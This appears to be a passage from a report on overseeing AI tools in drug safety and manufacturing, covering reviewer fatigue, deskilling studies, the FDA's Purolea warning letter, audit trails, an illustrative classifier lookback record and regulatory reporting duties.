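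Limiting how long each person reviews per day means the company has to train more reviewers before the AI's output gets worse. In the seriousness example, the 574 hours of extra reading would occupy about four people reviewing for 140 hours a month each. If nobody reviews for more than four hours a day, each person can do about 80 hours a month, so the company needs about seven trained reviewers. The total reading time is the same, and the reviewers can do other work for the rest of the day.

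Rotation helps most if the other work is different, because switching from one set of almost perfect output to another is unlikely to restore much attention. Reviewers could instead alternate between checking the tool's output and handling some cases without it, which would also maintain the skills they need if the company withdraws the tool.

### Whether staff can still work without the tool

Withdrawing an AI system works only if people can still do the job without it. The best-known evidence that they may lose this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for growths that could become cancer. AI systems can highlight possible growths on the screen.

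Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres and looked only at procedures done without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, gives the margin of error as a fall of between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

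The review calls the finding an early signal. The researchers didn't assign procedures at random, so differences between patients, the season or a longer trend could explain some or all of the fall. For example, if doctors used the AI for patients who were more likely to have growths, they would have found fewer in the other patients even if their skills hadn't changed. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a commentary, also urges caution about the result.

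A newer Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before using AI and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, the less experienced group's rate after AI was about the same as before it.

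The two studies conflict less than they appear to. For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. This is evidence against a fall as large as six points, but a fall of two to five points would fit both studies. The comparison is rough because the studies counted different kinds of growth. Some of the less experienced Norwegian doctors also did few procedures in the last phase, and one did only 14.

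Learning with AI may not be harmful in itself. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees taught with AI later did better in their own colonoscopies. But the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

Drug-safety staff could lose more skill than these doctors did. A doctor who uses AI still handles the instrument and looks at the bowel in every procedure, while a specialist whose software sorts all the reports may not sort one for two years. No study here measured that. Even a small loss could matter. In the seriousness example, withdrawing a tool that finds 92% of serious cases makes sense if staff find 95% themselves, but not if their rate has slipped to 90%.

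The company can check how well staff find serious cases by having them sort some reports each month without seeing the tool's labels. In the example, about 667 reports would contain 200 serious cases. If staff found 180 of them, their true detection rate would probably be between 85% and 93%, which would be good evidence of a decline from 95%. Reading 667 reports takes about 56 hours, or less than five hours a month over a year, and also keeps staff in practice.

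New employees need particular attention because they may never have done the work by hand. Bayer's staff learned to use MyGenAssist in a two-hour session, but learning to judge safety reports without help probably takes much longer. A company could require new staff to reach a set standard in sorting reports unaided before they review the tool's output.

If a test shows that staff can no longer match even the weakened tool, withdrawing it immediately is a poor option. The company can keep the tool as a second opinion, have people judge every report before they see the tool's label, and send each disagreement to the most experienced specialist. Staff then get practice on live cases again, and the company can withdraw the tool once they perform well enough without it.

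## The Purolea warning letter and the records a decline should leave

People who can't do a job without an AI tool can't check the tool's work either. US inspectors found an extreme case at Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. FDA's warning letter of 2 April, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), says the company used AI agents to write documents required by good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules and did not adequately review them. DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) reports that this was the first time FDA had cited a drug manufacturer for relying improperly on AI in its GMP duties.

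### What the inspectors found

During the inspection of 28 to 30 October 2025, the company told investigators that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA rules. It had used them to create drug specifications, procedures and master production records, which set out how staff must make and check each batch.

Purolea had also shipped drugs without process validation, which is gathering evidence that a manufacturing process reliably produces a drug that meets its specification. When the investigators pointed this out, the company said it hadn't known about the requirement because its AI agent "never told" it.

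FDA cited two sections of its drug manufacturing rules, neither of which mentions AI. It treated the failure to review the AI-generated documents as a violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c), which requires the quality unit to approve or reject procedures and specifications. For the missing validation, it cited 21 CFR 211.100, which covers written production procedures.

Purolea had stopped production by the time of the letter. If it starts again and uses AI for GMP work, FDA requires an authorised person from the quality unit to review and clear "any output or recommendations" from an AI agent. This full review is practical for procedures and specifications, because a small factory writes few of them. Read literally, the condition would also cover each of the 20,000 readings a vial camera makes per batch, which no quality unit could clear one by one. Other manufacturers can still base the amount of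 checking on a computer system's complexity and reliability, so the condition probably has little bearing on inspection cameras.

A signature alone would not have solved Purolea's problem. The eCFR text already requires one person to prepare and sign each master production record and a second person to check it independently and sign it. If neither knows that the process needs validation, both can sign a document that leaves it out. A checklist copied from section 211.100 wouldn't help, because the word "validation" doesn't appear there, so the reviewer has to know how FDA interprets the section.

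### Limits of the letter as a precedent

The Purolea letter is about missing review, not a measured decline in AI output. Nobody had recorded how good the AI's documents were at first, so the case can't show what FDA would expect of a company whose tool worked well and then got worse.

Purolea had many other violations. Investigators saw insects and filth in the factory. The company released products without testing them for microbes, failed to test its ingredients adequately, and sold unapproved treatments for shingles and genital herpes. FDA placed its comments on AI under a broader finding that the quality unit wasn't doing its job. The agency would very probably have sent a warning letter even if the company had never used AI.

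An attorney quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) said the warning letter does not mean the agency is against AI. PharmTech (2026) concluded that manufacturers can use AI to help draft documents if the results go through the normal quality controls. Both readings fit the letter, in which FDA sets a condition for using AI again but doesn't forbid it.

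FDA's requests for evidence are more relevant to a decline. The agency rejected Purolea's reply to the inspection partly because the company had not supplied supporting documents. It also asked which drugs the company had discontinued, when it last made them, and how it would verify that products still on the market met their specifications. A company whose AI tool has got worse should expect similar questions about which outputs the problem affected, when it ended, and how the company knows the outputs it accepted are sound.

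### Records to make before anything goes wrong

Some records are convincing only if the company wrote them before the decline. Suppose a monthly sample contains six missed serious cases. The company can easily defend continuing sampled review if its procedure had already set the limit at seven, but an inspector has good reason to doubt that decision if someone chose seven after seeing the result.

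For each tool, the company should have these records from the start:

- a risk assessment that explains what could go wrong and how much checking the risk justifies
- the approved version, its settings and its test results
- the performance measures, with a limit for each
- the conditions for tighter review, lighter review and withdrawal
- the continuity plan, with the result of its latest test.

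The European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), a set of guidelines on computer systems in drug factories, covers most of this list. Under these guidelines, manufacturers should be able to justify their acceptance criteria from a risk assessment, keep an inventory of their systems, and document and test a fallback such as manual working. The time needed to bring the fallback into use should suit the risk. A fallback that takes three weeks to staff would be too slow for a safety classifier with a 15-day deadline.

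CIOMS recommends setting conditions for when review becomes tighter or lighter. Annex 11 doesn't specifically require them, and a company could probably pass many inspections without them. Leaving them out would still be a mistake, because they establish in advance who can order the extra work and when it may stop.

### Which records the law requires

The rules that apply to a tool depend on where and how the company uses it. The US factory rules are binding on drug production, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 520/2012* (2012), as later amended, is binding on European safety work.

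Annex 11 and the European Commission's *Chapter 4* (2011), which covers documentation, both describe themselves as guidance for interpreting the EU's GMP directive. Inspectors still judge factories against them, so a manufacturer needs a good reason to depart from them. The CIOMS report, FDA's draft guidance on AI and the draft of Annex 22 have less weight than any of these.

| Record | US drug production | EU drug production | EU safety reporting |
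|---|---|---|---|
| Performance checks | Written programme and results | Periodic evaluation | Description of how the company monitors performance |
| Conditions for changing the review level | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Continuity plan | Not specified | Documented and tested fallback | Instructions for staff |
| Deviations | Record and justify each one | Signed authorisation and records of investigations | Major or critical ones in the master file until resolved |
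| Investigation | Written record with conclusions and follow-up | Root cause of critical incidents, leading to CAPA | Traceable steps, dates and decisions for safety concerns about a medicine |

The master file in the last column describes a company's whole pharmacovigilance system. Under the European rules, companies "may" use performance indicators, but the European Commission requires the file to describe how the company monitors the system's performance. A company that relies on an AI classifier but has no performance figures for it would have little to describe.

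The rules on investigating safety concerns cover medicines, not software, but if a classifier misses serious cases, the company may have to investigate whether a medicine is riskier than it had thought. If it does, it must be able to trace what it did, when, and how it reached its decision. Its records of the classifier's failure will be part of the evidence.

The European GMP guidelines may soon change. *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years* reports that inspectors planned to send the European Commission a final revision of Chapter 4 by the end of 2026, so companies should check which version applies when they write their procedures.

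### Version records and audit trails

Logging which version produced each output, as recommended for language models, can make a lookback much shorter. Suppose a bad update to the seriousness classifier went live on 20 September. The team could use the log to limit its rereading to about 2,500 of that month's 6,890 reports labelled non-serious. It would have to reread them all if it had neither the log nor another reliable record of the update.

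An audit trail automatically records who changed what data and when. Under Annex 11, manufacturers should consider one based on risk, document the reason for any change to GMP-relevant data, and review the trail regularly. Alstrup (2024), who leads the drafting of Annex 22, compared electronic records without a validated audit trail to pencil notes written by someone with an eraser at hand.

For AI output, the audit trail should preserve both the tool's original answer and the reviewer's correction. If a reviewer changes "non-serious" to "serious" and the software overwrites the first label, the safety database will be correct, but the team will lose the evidence that the tool missed a serious case and will be unable to calculate the tool's recall from its own records.

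Under Chapter 4, staff should record each action when they take it, sign and date any alteration, and keep the original entry readable. A team may therefore correct its first guess about the cause of a decline, but it shouldn't delete the guess, because the early entries show what the team knew at the time and why it acted as it did.

Companies have to keep some of these records for years after they stop using the tool. Under Chapter 4, manufacturers must keep a batch's records for one year after the batch expires or five years after its certification for sale, whichever is longer. If a manufacturer certifies a batch in January 2027 and it expires in January 2030, the manufacturer must keep the records until January 2032, a year longer than the US factory rules require. Under Chapter 4, manufacturers should also keep the raw data behind a process validation for at least as long as the records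 of the batches that relied on it. By the same logic, they should keep the vial camera's test images for as long as the records of the last batch the camera inspected.

The European Commission requires companies to keep safety data and documents on a medicine even longer, for as long as it is authorised and at least 10 years afterwards. A supplier will probably have retired a hosted language model long before then. The company won't be able to rerun it, so it needs to store the outputs, prompts, settings and test results while it still can.

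A vendor may hold some of this information. Since 12 February 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2025) has required contracts for outsourced safety tasks to describe each side's responsibilities and to give the drug company and regulators access for audits and inspections. But Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2025) notes that it is unclear which third parties count as subcontractors. A firm that processes cases with its own AI tool probably does, while a company that only supplies the underlying language model may not. The drug company should therefore put access to version records in the contract whether or not the law requires it.

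### A record for the seriousness classifier

The illustrative record below uses the earlier example of a classifier whose recall falls from 98% to 92% because it misses most serious cases from one partner. Every Friday, reviewers read 75 reports labelled non-serious, and seven misses within a calendar month trigger full review.

| Item | Entered | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 September, 15:40 | The third weekly sample brings the month's total to 7 misses in 225 reports. The limit of 7 dates from 2 March. |
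| Model version | 18 September, 15:55 | Version 3.2, decision threshold 0.40. The file matches the approved copy, and recall on the reference set is still 98%. |
| Outputs affected | 18 September, 16:20 | 10,844 reports labelled non-serious since 1 August. Amended on 22 September to 4,134 reports since 1 September, when the partner changed its export software. |
| Immediate containment | 18 September, 16:30 | Specialists read every new report that the tool labels non-serious before anyone files it. |
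| Decision | 18 September, 16:30 | The head of case processing orders full review and informs quality assurance. Both names are on file. |
| Lookback result | 30 September | Reviewers read all 4,134 reports and found 144 missed serious cases, 112 of them from the partner. A sample of 300 August reports contained 3 misses, which is normal. |
| Late reports sent | 30 September | 29 of the 144 cases were also unexpected. The company sent 21 to FDA on time and 8 between 9 and 12 days late. A list gives the dates of receipt and submission. |
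| Cause | 2 October | The new export cut each narrative after 500 characters. Given the full text, the tool found 176 of the partner's 180 serious cases. |
| CAPA | 9 October | Corrective: the partner restored full narratives on 25 September. Preventive: software now stops any narrative that has been cut off, and the partner must give 30 days' notice of changes. Each action has an owner and a due date. |
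| Evidence for return to normal review | 2 November | Under full review in October, the tool found 2,943 of 3,000 serious cases (98.1%), including 294 of the partner's 300 (98%). The limits set on 2 March are 97% overall and 95% for each partner. |
| Approval | 4 November | The heads of drug safety and quality assurance sign. Sampled review resumes on 5 November. |

The entry on the model version rules out restoring an older version as a remedy, because the software hadn't changed and still passed its reference set. The entry on the cause records an explanation that the team tested by giving the tool the missing text.

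The record should also explain why the scope was amended. When the alert went off, nobody knew the cause, so the company's rule called for a two-month lookback. Once the team had traced the problem to 1 September, it could read a sample from August instead of the whole month. An inspector who saw only the final figure of 4,134 might suspect that the company had cut the lookback to save time.

The order in which reviewers read the reports affects how many are late. In the example, 12 reviewers each spend four hours a day on the lookback, starting on Monday 21 September. They first read the reports that are still within the 15-day deadline, starting with the nearest deadlines, and then read the overdue ones. Eight of the 29 reports are late. If the reviewers had worked strictly backwards from the newest report, about 13 would have been late.

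The record also shows that the fault began on 1 September and the alert came 17 days later, after the deadline for the earliest cases had passed. A larger weekly sample, or a separate check on each partner, might have revealed the fault sooner. The company should record whether it considered these changes and why it adopted or rejected them.

If reviewers normally catch 90% of serious cases, about 16 more remain in the database. The company should record the measured catch rate next to the result so that nobody later mistakes 144 for the exact number.

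### When tighter review is a planned step and when it is a deviation

The eCFR text requires manufacturers to record and justify any departure from their written procedures. Moving to full review after a poor result is not a departure if the procedure calls for it, although the poor result itself may still be a deviation.

| Event | Treatment |
|---|---|
| The sample reaches the limit and the team starts full review | Planned step for the review, deviation for the poor performance |
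| Full review shows that the alert was a false alarm | Planned step, with a short note on why the team closed it |
| A manager orders full review before the sample reaches the limit | Planned step if the procedure allows it, otherwise a deviation |
| The sample reaches the limit but the team has too few reviewers and carries on as before | Deviation |
| The team returns to sampled review before meeting the conditions | Deviation |
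| The team wants a different limit | Change request, which needs approval before the new limit applies |

The procedure should let managers tighten review whenever they are worried. Otherwise, a cautious manager would have to file a deviation for checking extra output, while a careless one who waited would not.

The US rule on product complaints is a useful model for recording false alarms. If a manufacturer decides not to investigate a complaint, it must record the reason and the name of the person responsible for the decision. A similarly short note is enough for an alert that further checks have shown to be harmless.

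A decline may need investigation even if every batch has passed. FDA's *Questions and Answers Current Good Manufacturing Practice Requirements Records and Reports* advises that waste above the normal rate may need evaluation to find its cause and effect on quality. The advice doesn't mention AI, but its reasoning also applies to a vial camera that suddenly rejects twice as many vials as usual, because the manufacturer doesn't know what has changed, even if the remaining vials are all good.

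### When the company has to tell regulators

Under these rules, a company's duty to notify a regulator depends on the consequences of an AI tool getting worse, not on the decline alone.

The company sends a late safety report to the regulator as soon as it has assessed the case. In the United States, the 15-day deadline applies only to the 29 unexpected cases. The EU's medicines directive has a 15-day limit for all serious suspected reactions, whether or not the labelling lists them, and a 90-day limit for non-serious ones that occur in the EU. If the company had to report all 144 missed cases under the European rule, about 40 would be late instead of eight. The lookback team therefore needs to know where each case is reportable before deciding which to read first.

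The company must also record "major or critical" deviations from its European safety procedures in the master file, along with their impact and how it is managing them, and keep them there until they are resolved. The 2025 regulation doesn't define "major" or "critical". A fault that hid 144 serious cases and delayed dozens of reports would be hard to call minor. To avoid arguing about the classification during a crisis, the company can decide in advance that any late report of a serious case makes the deviation at least major.

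If the recovered cases suggest that a medicine has a new or greater risk, the company also has to report it to European regulators. The European Commission requires procedures for communicating effectively with authorities about changed risks and about corrective and preventive actions (CAPA). The company should be ready to explain any CAPA record that affected its safety reports, though this requirement doesn't imply that it must send regulators every one.

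In manufacturing, the company may have to alert FDA if a distributed batch fails its specification, or report a change to the model, as with the vial camera. FDA also asked Purolea to commit to notifying the agency before making drugs again, a duty most companies don't have.

When several reports are late for the same reason, a company would be wise to send the regulator a short explanation, even if no rule requires one. The regulator will see the dates anyway and, without an explanation, may suspect that the whole reporting system has failed.

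### Whether the paperwork discourages people from reporting problems

People may not report a problem if doing so means days of forms. A reviewer with a backlog can correct a wrong label in seconds and move on. If each correction required a formal investigation, the reviewer would have a strong reason to call the error a matter of judgement. The concern is reasonable, although none of the sources here measures how often this happens with AI tools.

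The paperwork would also be excessive for a drafting tool. In the earlier example, reviewers made 2,400 corrections a month to 1,000 cases. Ten minutes of paperwork for each correction would take 400 hours, more than the 333 hours the tool saved.

European lawmakers accepted a version of this argument in 2025. Companies previously had to enter any deviation from their safety procedures in the master file, but the European Commission limited this requirement to major and critical deviations to avoid "unnecessary administrative burden". Arthur Cox's *Pharmacovigilance legislative framework* says the change arguably lets companies focus on significant problems while regulators keep their oversight.

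The change applies only to the master file, so it doesn't excuse a company from keeping its own records of smaller problems. Drug factories have even less discretion over what to leave out. Annex 11 calls for all incidents to be reported and assessed, and EMEA (2008), published under the European agency's former initials, required even minor deviations to be included in the batch documentation and the periodic review of product quality.

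A company can reconcile these demands by varying the length of the record with the seriousness of the event. Software can automatically log each correction with the version, time and type of error. A false alert needs a few lines. A confirmed decline, a late report or a critical error needs the full record, with a lookback and a CAPA. Software can also fill in the alert time, the model version and the list of affected outputs, so people only have to write about the cause and the decision.

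This arrangement depends on sorting problems correctly. The AI tool that Sachin Bhandari described in Pharmaceutical Online proposed both the risk rating for each deviation and the content of the CAPA. When it rated serious deviations at the packaging site as low or medium, they may well have received a lighter investigation. A company that keeps shorter records for minor problems should therefore have a second person reread some of those records. If that person rereads 60 chosen at random and finds no problem that needed a full investigation, very probably fewer than 5% of the problems classed as minor were wrongly sorted. At ten minutes per record, the check takes ten hours.
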